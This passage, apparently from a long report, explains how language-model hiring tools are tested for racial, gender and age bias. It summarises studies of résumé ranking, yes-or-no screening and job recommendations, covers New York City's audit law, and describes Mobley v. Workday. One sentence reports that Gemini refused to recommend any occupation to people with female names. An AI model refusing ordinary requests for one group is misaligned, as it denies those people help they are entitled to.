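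The orders do little for a publisher whose harmless articles a filter misclassifies, because an advertiser can still independently choose to block "lesbian" or "bomb", and the orders don't require anyone to measure error rates by group. Christopher Kenna, who runs an advertising company for diverse audiences, told VideoWeek (2021) that lists with words such as "lesbian" and "black man" would not survive a discrimination case in court. The FTC's settlements don't test that argument, because they rest on competition law.

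## Testing résumé ranking and applicant screening

If Ikram gets no interview, the software may have rejected her application, ranked it too low, or kept her from hearing about the job at all. Companies can use language models for four hiring tasks, which fail in different ways:

| Task | What the software does | How Ikram could lose | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting an occupation | Guesses from her online biography what she does for a living | A recruiter searching for bookkeepers never finds her | True positive rate gap for each occupation |
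| Ranking résumés | Sorts applicants by how close their résumés are to the advert | Her file lands below the 20 that the recruiter opens | Impact ratio for the top k |
| Yes-or-no screening | Answers whether she should advance | The answer is no | Paired gap in yes answers |
| Recommending jobs | Chooses which adverts she sees | She never learns of a job she could have got | Difference in the jobs shown to similar people |

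The best-known test of résumé ranking found that models strongly favored white-associated names, while a recent test of yes-or-no screening found that most newer models slightly favored Black-associated names. Like the other main studies in this section, both tested models outside any business, so they are evidence of the first grade.

### Predicting an occupation from a biography

Recruiters often read people's websites to identify their occupations, and a classifier can do this faster. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) tested whether such classifiers work equally well for women and men. They collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. They removed the first sentence of each, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", and had classifiers predict the occupation from the rest. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns.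 Steed and colleagues later used a similar task to study whether bias carries over from a base model.

The simplest classifier, based only on which words appeared, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. The larger the share of women in an occupation, the better the classifier recognised women relative to men (a correlation of 0.85), so men were at a disadvantage in occupations where most people are women. Two more complex classifiers, both older in design than BERT, showed nearly the same correlation (0.86 and 0.82).

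The paper's main argument is that such errors compound an existing imbalance. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. Their share of the surgeons whom the classifier recognised was:

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.116

A recruiter who contacted only these surgeons would be choosing from a group that is 11.6% women. Whenever the smaller group also has the lower true positive rate, its share shrinks further. If past discrimination caused the original imbalance, the classifier adds to that injustice, even if nobody intended it.

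De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated repeated screening, in which only the people recognised in one round became candidates in the next. If the recognition rates for surgeons stayed constant, women's share would fall to 9.2% after a second round and 7.2% after a third. In the simulation, the gap in recognition rates also widened as women's share shrank, which sped up the decline.

The single-round calculation is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute. The simulation is much weaker evidence about real careers, because surgeons usually stay surgeons even when a search tool overlooks them, and new surgeons qualify every year.

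The gap also doesn't prove that the classifier reacted to gender itself, because women and men may specialise in different kinds of surgery and describe their work differently. To isolate the effect of gendered words, the researchers removed first names and swapped pronouns. This changed the predicted occupation for 5% to 12% of biographies, depending on the classifier. Deleting names and pronouns narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but other words, such as "husband" and "women", still gave clues to gender.

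### Ranking résumés by closeness to an advert

Software that ranks résumés by embeddings never answers a question about an applicant. It compares the embedding of the advert with that of each résumé, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

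Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models this way. They used 554 real résumés and 571 real job descriptions from nine occupations, including accountants, engineers and schoolteachers. They headed each résumé with the surname Williams and a first name associated with white men, white women, Black men or Black women. They treated the closest 10% of résumés as selected and tested whether each group had an equal share of them.

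The models significantly preferred white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%, with no significant difference in the rest. They preferred female-associated names in only 11.1% of tests. The effect of gender varied by race. White men and white women had similar selection rates, while Black women did much better than Black men. According to the University of Washington, where the researchers work, the models never favoured Black men's names over white men's.

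The 85.1% is how often a difference was statistically significant. It doesn't measure the size of the advantage or a white applicant's chance of beating an equally qualified Black one. When one of the models ranked accountants, for example, white names had an advantage of only about 10%.

A name can move a résumé up or down partly because the similarity scores are close together. Résumés from the right occupation scored just 0.0437 higher on average than résumés from other occupations. Two choices in the design of the test also affected the result:

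- **How common the names are.** In one set, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the US population. Changing how the names were matched could reverse which race the models favoured in most tests.
- **How long the résumés are.** In a shorter résumé, the name makes up more of the text. Shortening the résumés increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%.

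The models may therefore react partly to how common a name is. That would not lessen the harm to Ikram, whose name is rare in English text, but it affects what an auditor can conclude. Testing equally common names helps separate the effect of race from that of name frequency, while testing names in realistic proportions better shows what applicants would experience. The auditor should run both tests, using résumés of the length the employer normally receives.

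### How large the ranking gap is

Two years later, Wilson, Kang and colleagues reanalysed the results for one of the three models, GritLM, in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026). They calculated an impact ratio for the top 50 places in each ranking by dividing the lower of the selection rates for white men and Black men by the higher. The ratio averaged 0.763 but ranged from 0.042 to 1 across rankings.

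They counted a ranking as harmful if its ratio fell below a cut-off. The table compares their results with a calculation of what a fair lottery would produce if it drew 50 people from two large groups of equal size:

| | GritLM | Fair lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Ratio below 0.8 | 55% | 48% |
| Ratio below 0.666 | 21% | 12% |

A lottery would often split 50 places 22 to 28 or more unevenly, which gives a ratio below 0.8. GritLM's results are worse than the lottery's at both cut-offs, but most of the 55% could arise without racial bias. The lottery is only a rough comparison, because the same names and résumés recur throughout GritLM's rankings.

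The ratio also doesn't show which group did better, so a ranking that favoured Black men counts as harmful too. An auditor who wants to know whether the rankings disadvantage Black men should always divide their rate by white men's, then average across rankings. Averaging would mostly cancel out random differences and leave any consistent bias.

Wilson and colleagues chose 0.666 because they considered 20 to 30 the smallest statistically significant split. That would be true if each group had only 50 candidates. In a much larger pool, chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time.

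The paper also makes a broader criticism, that audits rarely report uncertainty. Of 28 published results on the fairness of hiring tools, 21 were single numbers with no range. The paper rates the knowledge behind its own reanalysis as weak because real hiring involves other models, more varied résumés and human reviewers.

### Asking a model for a yes or no

The largest recent test of yes-or-no screening is *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). The researchers took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of candidates for each advert, making 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was associated with white or Black people.

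The researchers prompted each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. Each prompt covered one candidate and gave the employer, job title, location and date of the advert, but no job description. The researchers used the setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible.

The table shows gaps in percentage points. A plus sign means the model favoured white-associated or male names, and a minus sign means it favoured Black-associated or female names. The table keeps the paper's order, but Claude Haiku 4.5 came out in 2025, not in 2024 as the paper states.

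| Model | Year | Answered yes | Race gap (95% range) | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to +0.02) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | −0.41 |
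| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (−0.40 to +0.07) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) | +0.11 |
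| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white-associated names. Of the 13 later models, four showed no significant gap and nine favoured Black-associated names. The gaps for Gemini and Grok are no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women, and the other two showed no significant gap.

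Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points is larger than the 1.6-point gap a field experiment found among large US employers. Comparing gaps in points can mislead when the overall rates differ. GPT-3.5-turbo answered "yes" to 91% of candidates, so its impact ratio was about 0.98. In the 2004 field experiment with white-sounding and Black-sounding names, employers called back so few applicants that a 3.2-point gap gave a ratio of about 0.67. Even the largest race gap in the table, for Llama 3.1 8B, corresponds to a ratio of 0.93.

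Even when the average gap between groups is near zero, an individual applicant may lose an interview because of a name. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), and the candidate with the white-associated name got the better answer in almost exactly half of them. Some of these differences may be random, since hosted models don't always give the same answer to the same input.

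GPT-oss-120b answered "yes" for 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test. This gap looks odd because both tests used the same prompt and similar profiles. The paper doesn't explain it, so the figures for that model deserve less weight.

### One model from 2023 and one prompt

Gao and colleagues describe the results as a reversal between generations of models. The evidence that later models don't favour white-associated names is fairly broad, covering 13 models from eight companies, but the claim about the earlier generation is based on GPT-3.5-turbo alone. The later models also go no further than April 2026, and many are small, cheap versions, so the study doesn't cover the strongest models now on sale.

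Other tests of early models gave mixed results. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, had five models write emails telling named applicants the outcome of their application. The prompt didn't state the outcome, so the model had to choose whether to accept or reject the applicant. Across more than two million emails, the gap in acceptance rates between the most and least accepted groups was 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Hispanic men often had the lowest rate. But Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, accepted Black women most often (55.4%) and white women least often (52.6%).

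GPT-3.5, also one of the five models, accepted women more often than men in all three ethnic groups, but it favoured men in the yes-or-no test. Models from the same family can therefore favour different groups depending on the request, and Gao and colleagues used only one prompt. After testing the employer's own prompt, an auditor should try a few rewordings to see whether the result holds.

Studies that included newer models agree better about gender than about race:

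- Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates.
- Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *JobFair*, found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare.
- An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, tested models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. According to their summary in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, they used about 361,000 fictitious résumés and found that the models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage.

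The disadvantage for Black men may be compatible with the yes-or-no results. Gao and colleagues report one gap by race and one by gender, but not the rate for Black men alone. If a model raised Black women's chances by 3 points and lowered Black men's by 1, the average would be a 1-point preference for Black-associated names.

A model that treats names equally can still have other biases. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that recent models were less biased by gender and race but still showed significant bias linked to applicants' educational background. An auditor can test for this by changing only the university and keeping the degree and grades the same.

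### Why the findings can all hold

The embedding models and the yes-or-no models received different training. Developers usually train a chat model to avoid discriminatory answers, and Gaebler and colleagues suspect this extra training produced the slight preference for women and non-white candidates. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models learned to place related texts close together, a task that does not teach a model to ignore names.

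This explanation is plausible but untested, and three embedding models are a small sample, especially as all three derive from Mistral 7B. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) found that the size and even the direction of gendered job associations varied between embedding models. An employer that uses a different embedding model therefore can't tell from these results whether that model shares GritLM's bias.

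Selecting a few people from the top of a ranking also magnifies a small preference. Suppose GPT-3.5-turbo's answers depended on a hidden score with a bell-shaped distribution, and a white-associated name raised that score by a fixed amount. The amount that explains the model's actual answers would have these effects:

| Rule | White-associated names selected | Black-associated names selected | Impact ratio |
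|---|---|---|---|
| 91% of candidates advance | 92.1% | 89.9% | 0.98 |
| Top 10% advance | 11.15% | 8.85% | 0.79 |

The preference is the same in both rows, but the software would pass the four-fifths rule under one selection rule and fail it under the other. This is one reason a test that selects the top 10% can find larger disparities than one in which most candidates get a "yes".

The age of the models may also matter. GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral 7B both date from 2023, while most of the models in the yes-or-no test are newer. But age cannot fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B came out within months of each other, and the smaller model favoured Black-associated names by 3.01 points while the larger one showed no significant gap.

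None of these studies separates the effects of training, selection rule and age. A better test would give the same résumés to related models and change one thing at a time. *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) takes a step toward this by comparing direct scoring with ranking on the same résumés. For Ikram's auditor, this means that a supplier that ranks résumés by embeddings can't rely on a study showing that chatbots treat names equally.

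### Choosing which jobs a person sees

A job site can disadvantage people before they apply, and the employer's records won't show it. Suppose 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women use a site that shows a well-paid job to 600 of the men and 300 of the women. If one in ten of each group shown the job apply, the employer gets 60 male and 30 female applicants. If it then interviews one in five of each, 12 men and 6 women get interviews. Male and female applicants have the same interview rate, so the employer's impact ratio is 1, even though a qualified woman on the site was half as likely as a qualified man to get an interview.

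The auditor therefore needs to run paired tests on the recommendations themselves. For each pair of profiles, she can compare the pay and seniority of the jobs shown and how high they appear in the list.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) summarises an audit in which Gelling and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemini to recommend occupations for people with different profiles. The models recommended practical, clerical and investigative work more often to men, and social and business roles more often to women. Differences by gender were stronger and more consistent than differences by race. Gemini refused to recommend any occupation to people with female names. An auditor should count refusals as results, because analysing only the recommendations would leave out the women who received none.

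### Wording in job adverts

Most hiring audits vary only the candidate, but Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, also varied the job advert. The researchers, who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, had six small open-weight models rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a person, much as a job site might when choosing which adverts to show.

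Half of the 40 adverts in their gender test used assertive words such as "competitive" and "decisive". The others used cooperative words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". The average scores were:

| Candidate | Assertive advert | Cooperative advert |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that assertive wording lowers women's scores. The wording affected women's scores more than men's, and only the change in women's scores was statistically significant. But the results could also be described as an advantage for women under cooperative wording, since women scored 0.42 above men with cooperative adverts and only 0.13 below them with assertive ones.

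The assertive and cooperative adverts were for different jobs as well as being worded differently. The assertive ones had titles such as "Regional Director", while the cooperative ones included "Patient Care Coordinator". When the models were given only the description, women's scores still differed by 0.69 between the two kinds of advert. When the models were given only the title, the scores did not differ significantly. The description therefore seems to matter more than the title.

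To test for racial bias, the researchers wrote 20 pairs of adverts with the same job title. In each pair, one advert promised equal opportunity, and the other asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style".

| Candidate's stated race | Equal-opportunity advert | Cultural-fit advert | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |
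| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
| Black or African American | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |

Cultural-fit wording lowered Black candidates' scores more than twice as much as white candidates' scores, yet white candidates had the lowest average under both kinds of advert. Reporting only the drop would suggest that Black candidates ended up behind, while reporting only the final scores would hide how strongly the wording affected them. The average also hides differences between models. With cultural-fit adverts, Mistral scored non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones.

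The models also rated the adverts while playing job seekers of a stated race. When the advert stressed cultural fit, Black personas' interest fell from 8.48 to 6.88, and white personas' interest fell from 8.11 to 7.42. If a job site used such ratings to guess which jobs people want, it might stop showing these adverts to Black users who would have applied. Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge that the ratings don't predict what real job seekers would do, because people also consider their income and other options.

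The effects are probably larger than they would be in practice, because the profiles were very short and stated the person's gender or race outright. A real résumé contains much more information and usually only hints at either. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

An advert's wording could also affect rankings that use embeddings. In two embedding models, the assertive adverts were closer than the cooperative ones to words such as "he" and "son". A résumé with similar associations might rank higher against an assertive advert, though the study didn't rank any résumés. Ikram's auditor can check this by running the same applicants against several versions of the bookkeeping advert. If rewording a sentence changes the impact ratio, the employer can edit the advert without changing the model.

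### Screeners that cannot judge competence

Software that gives every applicant the same score treats all groups equally but is useless for hiring. Webster tested for this problem in 13 versions of eight chatbots that were free to the public in mid-2025, asking each to act as an experienced recruiter and rate fictitious résumés from 1 to 100.

Webster first changed only the names. The direction of the bias varied with the chatbot and the job. For example, the standard version of Gemini rated an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a name from any group than when it had no name. The standard version of Grok looked almost perfectly fair on two of the three résumés, because changing the name did not change the average score.

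Webster then scored each résumé against its own job and two unrelated ones. For a job in human resources (HR), the standard versions of ChatGPT and Grok gave these average scores:

| Résumé | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| HR manager | 83 | 92 |
| Manager of a bank's call-centre team | 61 | 92 |
| Senior finance manager | 24 | 89 |

Grok's scores barely depended on whether the candidate had relevant experience, so its equal treatment of names is poor evidence of fairness. A less demanding check would have missed this problem. When Webster compared only the scores each résumé received for its own job, all 13 versions distinguished strong, middling and weak candidates.

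In a further test, some of the chatbots gave high scores to a résumé that used finance terms but showed no finance experience. Webster wrote two résumés for a finance director's job, each describing someone who had worked only in the service industry. One contained finance terms in absurd contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok gave the ordinary résumé 15 and the one with finance terms 92. The reasoning version of Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, gave them 10 and 89.5. The standard versions of ChatGPT and Gemini rated both résumés low.

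Auditors can also misread a low reliability score. The intraclass correlation, a standard measure of agreement between repeated ratings, compares the differences between résumés with the differences between repeated ratings of the same résumé. It can be close to zero when a model gives nearly every résumé the same score, however consistently it does so. Webster calls Grok unstable because its intraclass correlation was only 0.083, but Grok's scores for the résumés without names hardly changed from one attempt to the next. Reporting the actual spread of scores next to the correlation would show whether a model is inconsistent or gives nearly every résumé the same score.

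These were consumer chatbots tested with one prompt on three jobs, and newer versions may do better. But the same question applies to the yes-or-no results. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models pairs of equally qualified candidates but didn't test whether the models would reject an unqualified one. On the same set of candidates, the models answered "yes" anywhere from 13% to 91% of the time, so at least some of them must have been far too strict or far too lenient for any given employer.

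Before comparing any groups, Ikram's auditor can check this by having the software rank three invented résumés for the bookkeeping job: an experienced bookkeeper's, an equally polished one from a chef, and the chef's résumé with accounting terms added throughout. If either of the chef's résumés ranks near the bookkeeper's, the employer has a reason to stop using the software, whatever the impact ratio is.

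## Auditing a hiring product already in use

In a laboratory résumé test, the researcher chooses the applicants, the prompt and the selection rule, but an auditor of a product in use has to take all three as they are. Suppose Ikram's prospective employer asks for an audit of the software that ranked her. The applicants are real, so no two differ only in name. If people with Arabic names advance less often, the auditor has to check whether they also have less experience or apply for more competitive jobs.

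The employer's settings also affect how the product works. Workday, whose recruiting software is at the centre of the main US lawsuit on this subject, lets each customer switch its AI features on or off. Two employers with the same software can therefore run different systems, and a good audit result at one is weak evidence about the other.

The auditor also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, but many applicants never state this. The employer usually owns the applicants' data, while the vendor holds the model and can see how it works, so each can refer the auditor to the other.

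| Route | What the auditor can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own audit | Model versions, scores and settings | The vendor decides what to test and what to publish |
| Independent audit of records | What happened to real applicants, by group | The employer supplies the records, and group data are incomplete |
| Queries from outside | What happens to applications that the auditor wrote | Usually shows a rejection or an interview, not a score |
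| Court-ordered disclosure | Whatever the judge orders the parties to hand over | Slow, and legal privilege or a contract can block it |

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has made an independent audit of records a legal duty. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a rule that employers may not screen applicants with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The city's rules set out the procedure:

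1. **Get the records.** The auditor starts with what the tool did with real applicants. Several employers may combine their records. If there are too few, the auditor can use test data but has to explain why.
2. **Sort the applicants.** The groups are sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The auditor may not guess anyone's group, and reports how many applicants are of unknown group.
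3. **Calculate a rate for each group.** For a tool that says yes or no, this is the selection rate. For a tool that gives scores, it is the scoring rate, the share of the group that scored above the median for all applicants.
4. **Calculate the impact ratios.** The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, and may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.
5. **Publish.** The employer posts the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios on its website. It also has to tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

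Suppose the tool scores 600 men and 400 women, and 330 of the men and 170 of the women score above the median. The scoring rates are 55% and 42.5%, so the published impact ratio for women is 0.77. But if recruiters open only the top 50 files, 38 from men and 12 from women, they open women's files at 0.47 times the rate of men's. The employer could comply with the law without ever publishing the second figure.

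The law doesn't set a minimum ratio either. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a discrimination suit. The law also doesn't require audits to test for age or disability bias, so an audit that does only what the law requires would miss a bias against older applicants.

### Who complies

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that it needs no audit.

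In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no posted documents is breaking the law, which is what the title refers to. The published ratios are probably better than average, because an employer with a bad result has more reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

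A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the city's helpline never reached the right department. Penalties deter little if nobody looks for violations, even though they can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

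Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce this law. Ikram would have to know that software had ranked her and that the employer owed her a notice before she could complain about not receiving it.

### Testing from outside

An applicant can sometimes expose a biased product with a single paired test. In 2020 a woman over 55 applied to teach for iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, and its software rejected her. She applied again, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview. The EEOC sued, alleging that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 rejected applicants, without admitting wrongdoing.

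News reports often call this the first US settlement over AI hiring bias. The alleged rule was a manually entered age limit, so the case is not evidence about language models. Such a rule is also unusually easy to detect because it rejects everyone above the limit. If a language model lowered older applicants' chances by two percentage points, both applications in most pairs would get the same answer, and an auditor might need thousands of applications to find the gap. Fake applications on that scale would waste recruiters' time and could push real applicants down the list.

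Researchers are therefore looking for ways to learn more from each query. One such method is BAFA, which Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, designed for an auditor who can see a system's scores but not its parameters. (Hartmann also led the audit of moderation services that took five million queries.) The auditor begins with a large collection of texts, each with a correct label and a known group, and proceeds in rounds:

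1. Query the system with a small sample that includes every group and label.
2. Train two BERT-type models to imitate the system. Both must roughly reproduce the scores received so far, but one is trained to make the gap between groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between the two.
3. Query the texts on which the two imitations disagree most, because those answers rule out the most possibilities.
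4. Repeat until the two gaps are close enough together.

The gap here is the difference between two groups' AUC, the measure from the moderation audit that needs no threshold. This table shows how many queries the researchers needed before their average error fell below a target:

| Test | Target error | BAFA | Ordinary stratified sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
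| Toxic comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, 41-fold, came from a comment classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased by flipping training labels, giving it a large gap of about 0.14. The biographies are a better guide to hiring because the researchers used them to test an unmodified commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini. Its gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap itself, and an error target of 0.05 would be too loose to be useful.

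BAFA reduces the number of queries but not the labelling, since it needs a label and a group for every text in the collection. As in moderation, a group's AUC is also unchanged by a bias that lowers all of the group's scores equally, and such a bias could keep Ikram from getting an interview. An auditor using BAFA for hiring would have to adapt it to a measure that compares groups with each other, such as the selection rate.

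### Pooling several auditors' results

A single auditor may also have too few applicants from some groups. Several employers or charities could share their results, but data protection law restricts the sharing of résumés. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, propose that each auditor share only four numbers: how many texts from group A it sent to the model, how many of those got a positive decision, and the same two figures for group B. The combined gap is then:

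gap = (all positive decisions for A / all texts from A) − (all positive decisions for B / all texts from B)

Adding up all the auditors' counts before calculating the gap is more reliable than averaging the gaps they each find, because it gives exactly the result that one auditor with all the texts would get. In a simulation with 20 auditors whose texts differed greatly, many individually found a gap in the wrong direction.

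For hiring, though, that result can mislead. Suppose two employers use the same software:

| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer with an easy job to get | 45 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 0 points |
| Employer with a hard job to get | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 0 points |
| Both together | 46 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 32 points |

The software advances the two groups equally often at each employer, and the combined gap arises only because group B applied mostly for the job with the lower advancement rate. Pooling can also hide real gaps, as it did in the pymetrics data. Auditors of hiring software should report their four counts separately for each job and compare the groups within that job before combining counts across jobs.

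Pooling also requires auditors to trust each other, because nobody can check another auditor's counts without seeing the texts. A vendor's ally could join and report false counts. In the simulation, the true gap between comments about Christians and Muslims was 0.23, but two dishonest auditors alongside 20 honest ones were enough to make the model look fair.

The proposed defence, Auditopus, limits each auditor to a fixed number of queries per round and compares each auditor's new counts with its earlier ones. An honest auditor's results stay fairly steady because it keeps sampling from the same texts, but a dishonest one has to keep adjusting its numbers to cancel out everyone else's. Auditors give less weight to reports that don't fit the sender's past. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no moderately or very unfair model passed as fair. Models close to the line between fair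 and unfair were harder to protect, because a small shift can change the verdict. The defence also assumes that dishonest auditors don't work together, which is doubtful if one vendor has recruited them all.

### Mobley v. Workday: from the first complaint to the "agent" ruling

*Mobley v. Workday* is the fullest public test of court-ordered disclosure. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer turned him down, in some cases within hours (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday told ITPro that "the claims in the suit are false" and that its customers control their own hiring. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate (Strydom, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at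 the Employer’s Own Settings*, 2026), and no other court has found that they do.

A long run of rejections is weak evidence of bias by itself, because chances vary enormously between applicants and jobs, and some people would be rejected 100 times even if no software were involved. Employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be about 1 in 2,700, but it is higher for people whose chances are below average.

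The first obstacle was that US employment law mainly covers employers, and Workday was not the employer for these jobs. The court dismissed the original complaint but let Mobley amend it, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The EEOC then filed a brief supporting his claims.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers. She found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. The ruling relied heavily on how much of the decision Workday's AI allegedly made, as Akin explains in *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. A spreadsheet maker would not be liable if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and ignored the older ones, but Mobley's complaint describes software that does more than apply the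 employer's own criteria.

Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed the claim of disparate impact, which doesn't require intent. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. To establish it, a plaintiff has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice, and show that the practice caused the disparity.

### Certification for applicants over 40

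On May 16, 2025, Lin let Mobley's age claim go ahead as a nationwide "collective" that other applicants aged 40 or over could join (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). At this stage the plaintiff needs only plausible allegations that the members are in a similar position, so the order is not a finding against Workday. Its only direct result is that the court can have notices sent to the members.

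The order's definition of the group is useful to an auditor, because it separates the vendor's software from the employer's choices. To belong, an applicant must meet three conditions:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

The group excludes anyone whom the employer screened out with its own criteria. Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, but its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Under the order, a "low" rating could count as being denied a recommendation, and the parties have to work out where to draw the line.

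The choice of which ratings count as a recommendation could decide the audit's result. Suppose the feature rates 20% of younger applicants and 15% of older ones "strong", and 50% of younger and 48% of older ones at least "good". The impact ratio for older applicants is 0.75 if only "strong" counts as a recommendation and 0.96 if "good" counts too. An auditor should find out which ratings recruiters act on before looking at the results.

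Workday also argued that its tools could work differently at each employer. Lin answered that a single system can have an overall effect even if it has none in some places, but left Workday free to present evidence later that there is no single system.

### The dispute over bias tests and applicants' data

The plaintiffs asked to see Workday's bias-testing data, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on May 29, 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the tests to give legal advice. Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator, and telling customers in a fact sheet that it tests for bias did not waive the privilege.

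Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies run bias tests under their lawyers' direction so that the tests stay confidential. People outside the company then cannot check the claim "we test for bias", even if it is true. Ikram's employer should ask the vendor for a separate audit that the vendor agrees in advance to disclose.

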